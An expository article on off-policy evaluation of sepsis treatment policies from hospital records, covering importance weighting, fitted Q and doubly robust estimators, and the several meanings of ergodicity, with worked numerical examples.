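# Ergodicity assumptions and the evaluation of treatment policies from past data

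## Judging a treatment policy from past records

A treatment policy is a rule for making a series of medical decisions. For each condition a patient may be in, it gives the treatment to choose or the probability of choosing each treatment. Off-policy evaluation uses statistical methods to estimate how patients would fare under such a policy from the records of patients who were treated differently. Researchers use these methods when testing the policy on patients could harm them.

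Much of the medical work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) reports that sepsis affects more than 1.7 million adults a year in the United States and accounts for more than a third of hospital deaths there. Doctors give intravenous fluids to raise blood pressure and, if fluids are not enough, add vasopressors, drugs that raise it by narrowing the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* explains that the right balance between the two is still disputed. Too much fluid can collect in the tissues and damage organs days later, so a dose has to be judged by its later effects as well as the next blood pressure reading.

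*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the AI Clinician, a system that learned a dosing policy from the records of intensive-care patients. Researchers have both imitated and criticized it, and most later studies describe the problem in roughly the same way.

### Sepsis care as a decision problem

A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of decisions made in sequence. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the model's main assumption, that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

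For sepsis, the state is a summary of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and treatment so far, which analysts update every four hours. The AI Clinician sorts these summaries into 750 groups and treats each group as one state. An action is a pair of doses for the next four hours, with five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor, which gives 25 possible actions. The reward is zero until the stay ends, then +100 if the patient survives and −100 if they die. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same four-hour steps, doses and reward, but keeps the measurements as numbers instead of grouping them.

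A trajectory is one patient's recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards. In the AI Clinician's data, trajectories averaged about 14 steps, or a little over two days, and 22.5% of the patients died.

Hospital records don't come with states, time steps or rewards already defined, so the analyst has to choose them. The analysis treats patients in the same state as interchangeable, so the results depend heavily on how the analyst groups them. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, sorted patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point, and the resulting policies agreed with the first one on about 26% of treatment choices. The four-hour time step is also a compromise. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got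 their best and most stable results with steps of one and two hours. The AI Clinician's designers based the reward on survival at 90 days because treatments that improve short-term readings sometimes worsen long-term survival. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, preferred to base it on death in hospital, which is closer in time to the doses being studied.

Every evaluation involves two policies. The behaviour policy, here the clinicians' usual practice, produced the records. Nobody wrote it down, so analysts estimate it from how often clinicians chose each dose in each state. The target policy is the one to be judged, and it did not produce the records. The probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$ is $\pi_b(a\mid s)$ under the behaviour policy and $\pi(a\mid s)$ under the target policy.

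The value of a policy is the reward that patients would collect on average if doctors followed it:

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\Big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=1$, the value is the expected total reward. For processes that go on indefinitely, some methods use the long-run average reward per step instead.

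Discounting changes the figures considerably. Gottesman and colleagues roughly estimated the value of the care their own patients received. Of these patients, 21% died, the average stay lasted 13 steps, and $\gamma$ was 0.95. The average undiscounted reward is $79-21=58$, and multiplying by $0.95^{13}\approx 0.51$ gives about 30. With Pei and colleagues' discount factor of 0.99, the same care would have a value of about 51. A value is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the discount factor, and a higher value can come from shorter stays among survivors as well as from fewer deaths.

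### Why the policy cannot simply be tried

If doctors could follow the target policy with a few thousand patients, they could estimate its value by averaging the rewards. This is called on-policy evaluation and needs no special theory. But a policy that a computer has learned from records may be worse than current practice, and a hospital cannot ethically find that out by using it on patients and counting the deaths. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) stressed in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that they had judged their system only on past data and that it was nowhere near ready to direct the dosing of patients. A clinical trial can come later, but whoever approves it will want some reason to expect benefit.

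Records supply that reason only indirectly, because they show the outcome of the treatment each patient got, not what another dose would have done. If the target policy would have given more vasopressor at the third step, everything recorded after that step follows a dose the policy would not have given. Off-policy evaluation has to estimate these missing outcomes, and there are three basic ways to do it.

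### Importance weighting

The oldest method reweights the patients. Those whose doctors happened to act as the target policy would have acted count for more, and the others for less. For $N$ trajectories, where $G_i$ is the discounted total reward of trajectory $i$, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IW}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,G_i,\qquad w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}{\pi_b(a_t^i\mid s_t^i)}$$

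The importance weight $w_i$ is the probability of the recorded actions under the target policy divided by their probability under the behaviour policy.

In an example with a single decision, ten patients arrive in the same state. Clinicians give a vasopressor with probability 0.4 and otherwise fluids alone, while the target policy would give the vasopressor with probability 0.8. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value is its survival rate.

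| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Probability under clinicians | Probability under target policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vasopressor | 4 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| Fluids alone | 6 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1/3 |

Six of the ten survived. The weighted estimate for the target policy is $(3\times 2+3\times\tfrac13)/10=0.70$, or 70% survival against the clinicians' 60%.

The same table shows how fragile such an estimate can be. The four patients in the vasopressor group carry most of the weight, so one more death among them would cut the estimate from 70% to 50%. One more death among the other six would cut it only to about 67%. In a real stay, each patient's weight is the product of a dozen or more such ratios, so a few trajectories can carry nearly all of the total weight.

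If the analyst knows the behaviour policy's probabilities exactly, the method is unbiased, meaning that its errors average out to zero over many repetitions. A common variant, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$. Suppose the clinicians had chosen by flipping a fair coin, and by chance only four patients got the vasopressor. The weights become 1.6 and 0.4, the plain estimate falls to 60%, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 8.8, brings it back to about 68%. The variant has some bias in small samples but usually much less variance. The AI Clinician's designers used it.

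### Fitted Q evaluation

A second approach leaves the weights out and builds a model of what each treatment leads to. Its central quantity is $Q(s,a)$, the expected discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed fitted Q evaluation, which estimates this quantity by repeated regression. Each item of data is one recorded step: a state $s_i$, an action $a_i$, a reward $r_i$ and the next state $s_i'$. Round $k$ picks the function $f$ that solves

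$$Q_k=\arg\min_{f}\sum_i\Big(f(s_i,a_i)-\Big[r_i+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_i')\,Q_{k-1}(s_i',a)\Big]\Big)^2$$

The regression target, in square brackets, is the reward just received plus the previous round's forecast for the next state, averaged over the actions the target policy might take there. The forecast term is zero when a step ends the stay.

Suppose $Q_0$ is zero everywhere. In the first round, only the last step of each stay has a reward to learn from, so $Q_1$ predicts survival from the final decisions alone. Each later round extends the prediction back another four hours, until it covers the decisions made on admission. The estimated value of the target policy is the average of the final $Q$ over the patients' first states and the actions the policy would take in them. For the ten patients, the regression gives survival rates of 75% with the vasopressor and 50% without, so the estimate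 is again $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.5$, or 70%.

Fitted Q evaluation gives far steadier results than importance weighting on long stays because it doesn't multiply ratios. But the fitted function returns a value for every dose in every state, and it is extrapolating when no clinician gave that dose to such a patient. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting bias is hard to measure from the data. For a safety decision, this is arguably worse than an error bar that is visibly too wide.

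### The doubly robust combination

Jiang and Li's own estimator starts from a value model and uses importance weights to correct it. For each trajectory it works backwards from the end, where the estimate is zero:

$$\hat V_t=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_t)\,\hat Q(s_t,a)+\rho_t\Big(r_t+\gamma\hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The first term is the model's forecast. The bracket measures how far the recorded course differed from that forecast, and $\rho_t$ weights the difference by how much more likely the recorded action was under the target policy. The final estimate is the average of $\hat V_0$ over the patients.

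Suppose a poor model puts survival with the vasopressor at 60% instead of 75%, but correctly puts survival with fluids at 50%. Used alone, it gives the target policy a value of 58%. Three of the four vasopressor patients survived, compared with the model's prediction of 2.4. Multiplying the surplus of 0.6 by the weight of 2 and dividing by ten patients adds 12 points, which brings the estimate back to 70%. If instead the model is correct but the weights are wrong, the surplus is zero in both groups, so the weights have no effect and the estimate is still 70%. The method is called "doubly robust" because, with enough data, the estimate is right if either the value model or the behaviour probabilities are right.

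The combination cannot remove all the noise. Jiang and Li show that even a perfect value model removes only the noise from which actions the clinicians happened to choose, leaving the noise from randomness in how patients respond.

### What the estimators have in common

None of the three is best everywhere. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments. A hybrid of fitted Q evaluation with importance weights came within 10% of the best result in 30% of conditions, fitted Q evaluation alone in about 24%, and the best of the pure weighting methods in about 5%. They could measure how accurate each method was because they ran each target policy 10,000 times in simulation to learn its true value, but nobody knows the true values of policies for treating sepsis patients.

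Researchers often run more than one estimator. Pei and colleagues report both doubly robust and fitted Q estimates, reasoning that the doubly robust method fails through unstable weights and fitted Q through extrapolation, so agreement between them is stronger evidence than either estimate alone. This is reasonable up to a point, but Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that estimators can agree because they share an assumption, and two shared assumptions matter especially in medicine.

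Overlap means that, in each state, the clinicians whose decisions were recorded had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. If no clinician had given any of the ten patients a vasopressor, we could not have estimated how they would have fared on one by reweighting the records.

Confounding occurs when something that affects both the treatment and the outcome makes the treatment look better or worse than it is. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so a helpful drug can look deadly if the record leaves out some of what the doctor saw. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can confirm that nothing was left out.

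Many theoretical guarantees in this field also assume ergodicity, which means roughly that the process keeps returning to its states, so that enough data shows its long-run behaviour. *A Behavior Regularized Implicit Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) makes this assumption explicitly and cites five earlier papers as precedent. Importance weighting over complete, separate hospital stays can work without it, since it averages over patients rather than estimating the long-run behaviour of a single endless stay. Methods that infer long-run results from short stretches of data generally cannot. In *Offline Policy Comparison under Limited Historical Agent-Environment Interactions*, Dereventsov, Daws and Webster (2021) object that most conventional evaluation methods need large amounts of data and rely on its ergodicity, which nobody can guarantee in critical applications. A sepsis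 patient leaves intensive care alive or dies there, and a patient who has died does not return to an earlier state. If the assumption fails in such cases, what can we learn from past treatment records about a policy before anyone follows it?

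## What ergodicity means

Ergodicity has several meanings. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) traces the term to thermodynamics. In physics it means that the average over time in one system equals the average over many copies of the system at one moment. Researchers now also apply the word to Markov chains, decision processes, rewards, sets of records and groups of people. A treatment problem can be ergodic in one of these senses and not in another, so it is hard to judge a method that "assumes ergodicity" without knowing which sense its designers meant.

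### Ergodic Markov chains

A Markov chain moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend only on the present state. A decision process becomes a Markov chain once doctors follow one fixed policy, because the policy determines the probability of each treatment in each state. For example, a patient with a chronic illness might be either well or relapsed. Each month, a well patient relapses with probability 0.1 and a relapsed patient recovers with probability 0.3.

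Huang (2020), in *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard conditions for an ergodic chain:

- It is irreducible, meaning that it can reach every state from every other.
- It is positive recurrent, meaning that the expected time to return to each state is finite.
- It is aperiodic, meaning that it does not run in a fixed cycle. Formally, the possible return times to a state have no common factor above 1.

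The patient's chain meets all of them. Patients can move in both directions, and they can also stay where they are, so there is no fixed cycle. A relapsed patient is still relapsed a month later with probability 0.7, which counts as a return after one month. Otherwise, the patient has recovered by the end of that month and relapses again ten months later on average. The expected return time for relapse is therefore $0.7\times1+0.3\times11=4$ months.

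An irreducible chain with finitely many states is always positive recurrent, but one with infinitely many states may not be. For example, a counter that goes up or down by one with equal probability is certain to return to zero eventually, but the expected wait is infinite. Aperiodicity excludes cases like a drug that patients take every other month. They are on the drug half the time, but the probability that a patient who started in January is on it in a given month is always 0 or 1, so it never converges to one half.

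In a stationary distribution, the share of patients in each state stays the same from one step to the next. If a share $p$ of patients is relapsed, then $0.1(1-p)$ relapse each month and $0.3p$ recover, and these flows balance at $p=0.25$. An ergodic chain has exactly one stationary distribution, which also gives the long-run share of time each patient spends in each state. Patients here spend one month in four relapsed, which matches the return time.

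Mixing is the chain's approach to its stationary distribution. If $p_0$ is the probability that a patient is relapsed at the start, the probability after $t$ months is

$$p_t=0.25+(p_0-0.25)\times0.6^{t}$$

Each month, the difference between a patient who started well and one who started relapsed shrinks to $1-0.1-0.3=0.6$ of its previous value.

| Months | Chance of being relapsed, starting well | Chance of being relapsed, starting relapsed |
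|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 16% | 52% |
| 5 | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| 10 | 24.8% | 25.5% |

Ergodicity guarantees that mixing happens, but not that it happens quickly. If relapse and recovery were both ten times rarer, patients would still spend 25% of their time relapsed, but the initial difference would be multiplied by 0.96 each month. Two thirds of it would remain after ten months, and it would take more than nine years to fall below 1%.

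Now suppose that a relapsed patient also has a 2% chance of dying each month, which lowers the chance of staying relapsed from 70% to 68%. Death is an absorbing state, one that a patient never leaves, so the chain is no longer irreducible. Its only stationary distribution puts every patient in the death state. Yet a patient who starts well lives another 17.5 years on average, and after the first year about 24% of the survivors are relapsed at any time. Their records look almost the same as records from the chain without death. The stationary distribution cannot help a doctor choose between two drugs, because all patients eventually die whichever drug they take. Restarting the process after each ending, as Huang does, restores a useful stationary distribution, but it describes a succession of patients rather than one patient's future.

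### Ergodic decision processes and the unichain condition

A Markov decision process is ergodic if every policy produces an ergodic chain. This is a much stronger requirement than ergodicity under one policy, because it covers policies that no doctor would follow. Suppose that patients recover from a relapse only if they take a drug. If doctors never give the drug, patients who relapse stay relapsed. The decision process is therefore not ergodic, even though the chain under ordinary care is.

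The unichain condition is weaker. A recurrent class is a set of states that a chain never leaves once it enters, and in which it keeps returning to every state. A decision process is unichain if, under every policy, the chain has exactly one recurrent class, though it may pass through other states first. Never treating relapses produces one recurrent class, because all patients end up relapsed. But suppose a preventive drug stops well patients from relapsing. A policy that gave the drug and never treated relapses would keep well patients well and relapsed patients relapsed forever. There would be two recurrent classes, and a patient's long-run health would depend entirely on their starting state.

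Most purposes require less than this. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) explains that a good policy can be learned if the best policy is unique and leads to a single recurrent class, and if every other state can be escaped. For evaluating a policy, only the chains produced by the behaviour policy and the target policy matter, and *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Gao and Zha, 2020) assumes ergodicity just for those two.

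Death makes the patient's decision process non-ergodic, but if all patients eventually die under every policy, there is only one recurrent class and the process is unichain. Theorems that need only the unichain condition then apply, and the long-run average reward is the reward the analyst assigns to being dead. If the analyst instead models a hospital stay with both discharge and death as absorbing states, there are two recurrent classes, and the unichain condition fails as well. Doctors want to know the share of patients who reach each of these states, which depends on their treatment.

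### Records that already represent the long run

Some researchers make the assumption about the data instead. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) assumes that, under the behaviour policy, the state has the same distribution at every recorded step. In the example without deaths, 25% of patients would have to be in relapse in every month of the records, including the first. An ergodic chain approaches this distribution only over time, and medical records usually begin when a patient has a health problem, so the early months may not satisfy the assumption.

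Suppose a clinic enrols patients when they relapse and records their condition for three months. If 100%, 70% and 52% of them are relapsed in successive months, patients are relapsed in 74% of the recorded months, compared with 25% in the long run. Extending the records to a year lowers this only to 41%. Wang and colleagues object to earlier methods on these grounds, since hospitals and other institutions often have few trajectories, each of limited length, that may not have mixed yet.

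Enrolling 100,000 patients instead of 100 would not solve the problem, because it would only give the clinic a more precise estimate of 74%. A larger sample reduces random error, but only longer records or a suitable correction can remove the influence of the starting state. Dereventsov and colleagues conflate these problems. They object to the ergodicity assumption without defining it, on the grounds that critical applications produce too few records. Their method is also for contextual bandits, problems in which a decision does not affect the next state, so there is no chain that could be ergodic or not. Their complaint about scarce data is fair, but it applies whether or not a process is ergodic.

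Stationarity is a separate property, and the word can mean either that the transition probabilities stay constant or that the distribution of states does. At the clinic, the probabilities of relapse and recovery never change, but the share of relapsed patients falls every month. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) separates processes with constant transition probabilities from those whose probabilities vary with time, as they would if medical care improved. A constant distribution doesn't imply ergodicity. If half the patients are permanently well and half permanently relapsed, 50% are relapsed every month, but no patient spends half their time relapsed.

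Ergodicity does not guarantee overlap either. If clinicians treat every relapse with the same drug, the chain can be ergodic while the records contain no information about any other drug. If they choose between two drugs by flipping a coin, the records overlap with any policy that uses only those drugs, but the chain can still fail to be ergodic because patients can die. Wang and colleagues therefore state the two assumptions separately.

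The terms do sometimes run together. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) discusses an "ergodicity assumption" from earlier work that is closer to overlap:

$$B_1\,\mu_0(s)\le d^{\pi}(s)\le B_2\,\mu_0(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and policy } \pi$$

Here $\mu_0(s)$ is the share of trajectories that start in state $s$, $d^{\pi}(s)$ is the discounted share of time spent there under policy $\pi$, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ are constants. The assumption limits how much policies can differ in the states they visit. It fails in medicine because no trajectory starts with the patient dead, so $\mu_0$ is zero for death, and the upper limit then requires that no patient ever die under any policy.

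### Reward ergodicity

Baumann and colleagues apply the word to rewards. They ask whether the average reward over many trajectories equals the long-run average along a single one. Write $r_t^{(i)}$ for the reward at step $t$ of trajectory $i$. In the strong form of their definition, a reward process is ergodic if, for every step $t$ and every trajectory $i$,

$$\lim_{N\to\infty}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}r_t^{(j)}=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}r_k^{(i)}$$

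with probability 1. The left side averages over patients at one step, and the right side averages over time for one patient. In the weaker, asymptotic form, $t$ also goes to infinity on the left, so the two averages have to agree only eventually.

Suppose a patient earns one point for each month spent well. In the chain without deaths, every patient's long-run average is 0.75. If all patients start well, the average over patients in the first month is 1, so the strong form fails even though the chain is ergodic. The strong form holds if 25% of patients start relapsed, and the asymptotic form holds in both cases. More generally, Baumann and colleagues prove that in chains with finitely many states, rewards are strongly ergodic if the chain is ergodic and starts in its stationary distribution, and asymptotically ergodic if the chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class.

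#### The delivery robot

Baumann and colleagues open with the example of a robot that earns 100 points for each delivery and loses one point per time step. A safe route takes 20 steps, so each trip earns 80 points. A direct route is twice as fast, at 10 steps, but it leads through a busy area. On average, one direct trip in 100 ends with people there wrecking the robot, which can then earn nothing more. The expected reward for one direct trip is $0.99\times90$, or about 89 points. They conclude that the direct route has the higher expected reward, even though a robot that keeps taking it will almost certainly be destroyed.

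However, this average covers only one trip. Over $n$ trips, the safe route earns $80n$ points, and the expected total on the direct route is

$$90\sum_{k=1}^{n}0.99^{k}=8910\,(1-0.99^{n})$$

The direct route's expected total is about 7 points higher than the safe route's after 22 trips and about 1 point lower after 23. It never exceeds 8,910, however long the robot works. Direct trips take half as long, so if we compare equal working times instead of equal numbers of trips, the safe route moves ahead later, after about 1,900 steps. The ordinary expected total therefore favours the safe route over a long enough horizon, and the mistake in the example is to plan only one trip ahead.

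For a while, the expected total favors the safe route even though the typical robot earns more on the direct one. After 23 direct trips, 79% of robots are still working and have earned 2,070 points each, compared with 1,840 on the safe route. The median robot earns more on the direct route for up to 76 trips.

The direct route in this example fails the strong form of ergodicity, because early rewards are positive on average while every robot's long-run average is zero. But destruction is a single absorbing state, so by the paper's theorem the rewards are asymptotically ergodic, with both averages ending at zero. The same is true of patients who face a 2% monthly risk of death while relapsed. Baumann and colleagues list absorbing states among the things that break ergodicity, but a single absorbing state that everyone eventually reaches breaks only the strong form.

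#### The coin toss

Their other example is more convincing. A player starts with 100 points and stakes a fraction $\alpha$ of their current wealth on each toss of a fair coin. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. Expected wealth grows by a factor of $1+0.05\alpha$ per round, so staking everything maximizes it after any number of rounds. But a player who stakes everything and gets one head and one tail goes from 100 points to 90. With equal numbers of heads and tails, that player loses about 5% per round, because $\sqrt{1.5\times0.6}\approx0.95$.

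| Stake each round | Expected wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13,150 | 0.5 |
| Half | 1,181 | 100 |
| A quarter | 346 | 186 |

Among players who stake everything, about 14% are ahead after 100 rounds, and a few enormous winners account for most of the expected wealth. A longer horizon corrects the robot's mistake, but here it leaves fewer players ahead, only about one in 7,000 after 1,000 rounds. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, also learned a strategy that loses money over time.

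The two averages differ because the rewards compound, so the size of each win or loss depends on the wealth left by earlier ones. If the state leaves out wealth, the rewards violate the Markov assumption, and if it includes wealth, it never settles into a stationary distribution. One remedy is to measure the logarithm of wealth instead. Each toss then adds or subtracts a fixed amount, the average over players agrees with the average over time, and the best stake is a quarter of the player's wealth. Baumann and colleagues describe algorithms that learn such a transformation from data, but researchers have tried them only on fairly simple tasks.

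They note that multiplicative growth is common in biology, so a treatment policy whose reward depended on the size of a tumour or a bacterial population might face a similar problem. The usual sepsis reward doesn't compound. Each patient contributes +100 or −100 once, so the undiscounted average over patients is the survival rate on another scale. The long-run average along one trajectory would be useless, because a single reward averaged over infinite time is zero whether the patient lived or died. The rewards are thus asymptotically ergodic, but only trivially, and this property doesn't help determine which policy saves more lives.

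### From the group to the individual

In psychology and much of medicine, ergodicity concerns whether findings about a group also hold for its members. *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* describes a spreadsheet with 100 people as rows and 100 occasions as columns. If the process is ergodic, the average down any column equals the average along any row. If smoking were ergodic and 20% of people smoked, everyone would be a smoker for 20% of their life.

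The psychologist Peter Molenaar introduced this use of the word. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, gives two conditions for a normally distributed process to be ergodic. The process must be stationary, with a constant average, no cycles, and links between measurements that depend only on the time between them. Every person must also follow exactly the same model of change. Because people learn, develop and differ from one another, Molenaar considers most psychological processes non-ergodic and concludes that researchers have to study individuals over time.

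Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, tested the idea on six sets of repeated measurements, mostly of mood. They calculated correlations within each person over time and across people on single occasions. In a sample of 78 people, more than half of whom had an anxiety or depressive disorder, the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure averaged 0.47 within persons and 0.75 across them. Over all six samples, the average within-person and across-person correlations agreed in four of nine comparisons. Correlations varied 2.09 to 4 times as much from person to person as from one occasion to another.

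Some of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that individual scores varied 7.85 times as much within persons as within groups, on average. But the group figure appears to be the variation in group averages, which vary less than single scores. With 78 people, even an ergodic process would give a ratio of about $\sqrt{78}$, or 8.8, and the ratios in that sample run from 7 to 10. The differences between people's correlations are better evidence. With about 130 measurements per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation across people of roughly 0.07 in the correlation between depressed mood and loss of pleasure, but the actual figure was 0.23.

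Sometimes a relationship found across people reverses within each person. Fisher and colleagues give the example of typing, where fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones, but each typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, studied brain scans of more than 4,000 young people who had to stop themselves from pressing a button. They found that in some brain networks, the link between activity and reaction time had opposite signs across participants and within them. *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* notes that people with mood disorders have higher levels of the hormone cortisol on average, while a study of 30 individuals found that the link between mood and cortisol differed greatly from one person to the next.

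Adolf and Fried, in *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*, replied to Fisher and colleagues that group findings can apply to individuals even without full ergodicity. Researchers can account for differences between people if they know which ones matter. Randomizing a treatment also balances unknown differences, so its effect describes the average person if that effect is stable over time. This seems right, and it makes the failure of ergodicity a matter of degree. Researchers still can't easily know when they have accounted for enough of the differences, because current tests can detect violations of ergodicity but cannot confirm that it holds, as *Beyond the cross‐section* points out.

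The same difficulty affects the transition probabilities that analysts estimate from treatment records. *Latent transitions of ego depletion during pharmacological therapy*, a study of people with newly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis, warns that its transition probabilities describe regularities across patients and not how any single patient changes. Suppose that half the patients in the earlier example relapse with a monthly probability of 0.02 and the other half with 0.18, while all recover with probability 0.3 and none die. In the long run, the low-risk patients spend about 6% of their time relapsed and the high-risk patients 37.5%. An analyst who pools enough long-run records and fits a single chain will estimate a relapse probability of 0.084 and predict that patients spend 22% of their time relapsed. This is the correct average across patients, but it matches neither group. The pooled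 process also isn't Markov, because a patient who has relapsed recently is more likely to be at high risk, so earlier states help to predict the next one.

Off-policy evaluation estimates an average over patients, so it can give the right value for a policy even when individuals differ in this way. But a policy with a higher value is better for patients on average and may still be worse for some of them.

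## How ergodicity lets short records predict long-run results

Importance weighting over whole trajectories does not require ergodicity, but it needs an enormous number of patients once treatment involves more than a few decisions. If the process is ergodic, analysts can instead weight the individual steps of a record, and longer records then improve the estimate.

### The cost of weighting whole trajectories

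Suppose doctors make 20 yes-or-no decisions about each patient by flipping a coin, and the target policy prescribes a definite answer each time. A patient's treatment matches the policy at all 20 decisions with probability $1/2^{20}$, or about one in a million. Among 20,000 patients, the expected number of matches is 0.02. Patients who don't match have a weight of zero, so about 98% of the time the estimate is zero however good the policy is. Otherwise, usually one patient matches, with a weight of about a million, and the estimate is about 52 times that patient's reward. The method is still unbiased because these errors average out over many sets of records, but a hospital has only one set, so its estimate is likely to be far off.

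The problem is milder when the target policy also involves some chance, but it still grows quickly with the number of decisions. In the earlier vasopressor example, clinicians gave the drug with probability 0.4 and the target policy with probability 0.8. The average squared weight for one such decision is $0.4\times2^2+0.6\times(1/3)^2\approx1.67$, and over a series of independent decisions these averages multiply. Trajectories in the AI Clinician's data average 14 steps, and over that many steps the product is about 1,280. By a common rule of thumb, 20,000 weighted patients then carry as much information as 16 equally weighted ones, and after 20 steps they carry less information than one equally weighted patient.

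Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon" in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, noting that the variance generally grows exponentially with the number of steps, even with weighted importance sampling. Another refinement weights each reward only by the decisions made up to that point, since later decisions cannot affect it, but the last rewards in a long record are still multiplied by almost the full product.

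### Weighting states instead

Liu, Tang and colleagues illustrate their remedy with states arranged in a circle. One policy moves clockwise more often than not, and the other moves counterclockwise with the same probability. The two policies produce very different histories, so the weights of whole trajectories vary enormously. But both policies spend the same share of time in every state, so an analyst estimating the target policy's average reward only has to correct for the current action.

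Usually the shares of time differ too, and the analyst has to correct for both. Let $d^{\pi}(s)$ be the long-run share of time spent in state $s$ under the target policy, and $d^{b}(s)$ the share under the behaviour policy. The long-run average reward of the target policy, $\eta$, is

$$\eta=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_{s,a}d^{b}(s)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)\;w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\;r(s,a)$$

$$w(s)=\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{b}(s)},\qquad \rho(s,a)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_b(a\mid s)}$$

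The second sum is an average over single steps taken by the clinicians. Each step is weighted by one ratio for the state and one for the action, so the sum contains no product of ratios over time.

The difficulty is that nobody has followed the target policy, so $d^{\pi}$ is unknown. However, it is a stationary distribution, so the share of time spent in each state must equal the flow into that state:

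$$d^{\pi}(s')=\sum_{s,a}d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Replacing $d^{\pi}$ with $w\,d^{b}$ and $\pi$ with $\rho\,\pi_b$ gives the equation that the ratio has to satisfy:

$$w(s')\,d^{b}(s')=\sum_{s,a}w(s)\,\rho(s,a)\;d^{b}(s)\,\pi_b(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The product of the last three factors is the share of recorded steps that go from $s$ through action $a$ to $s'$. An analyst can get this share by counting, so only $w$ remains to be found.

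Take the patients who relapse with probability 0.1 a month and recover with probability 0.3, and ignore deaths. Suppose that the recovery rate is an average of two treatments. Relapsed patients recover with probability 0.5 if they take a drug and 0.1 if they don't, and doctors decide by flipping a coin. The target policy always gives the drug. In 10,000 recorded months, 2,500 end in relapse:

| How the month began | Months ending in relapse | Action ratio $\rho$ |
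|---|---|---|
| Well | 750 | 1 |
| Relapsed, drug given | 625 | 2 |
| Relapsed, no drug | 1,125 | 0 |

The equation for the relapsed state is therefore $2{,}500\,w_R=750\,w_W+2\times625\,w_R$, which gives $w_R=0.6\,w_W$. The weights must average 1 over the records, in which patients are well 75% of the time, so $w_W=10/9$ and $w_R=2/3$. If each month spent well earns one point, the target policy's estimated average is $0.75\times10/9$, or 83% of months spent well, compared with 75% under the doctors. This matches the true value, because a chain with relapse probability 0.1 and recovery probability 0.5 spends one month in six relapsed. The largest weight on any month is $2\times2/3$, or about 1.3, however long the records are. Weighting whole trajectories over 80 months, about 20 of them in relapse, would again produce weights of around a million.

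Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) prove in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* that $w(s)\rho(s,a)$ is the average of the whole-trajectory weights over all histories that lead to the same state and action. In a Markov process, how a patient reached a state doesn't affect what happens next, so the differences between those weights only add noise, which the averaging removes.

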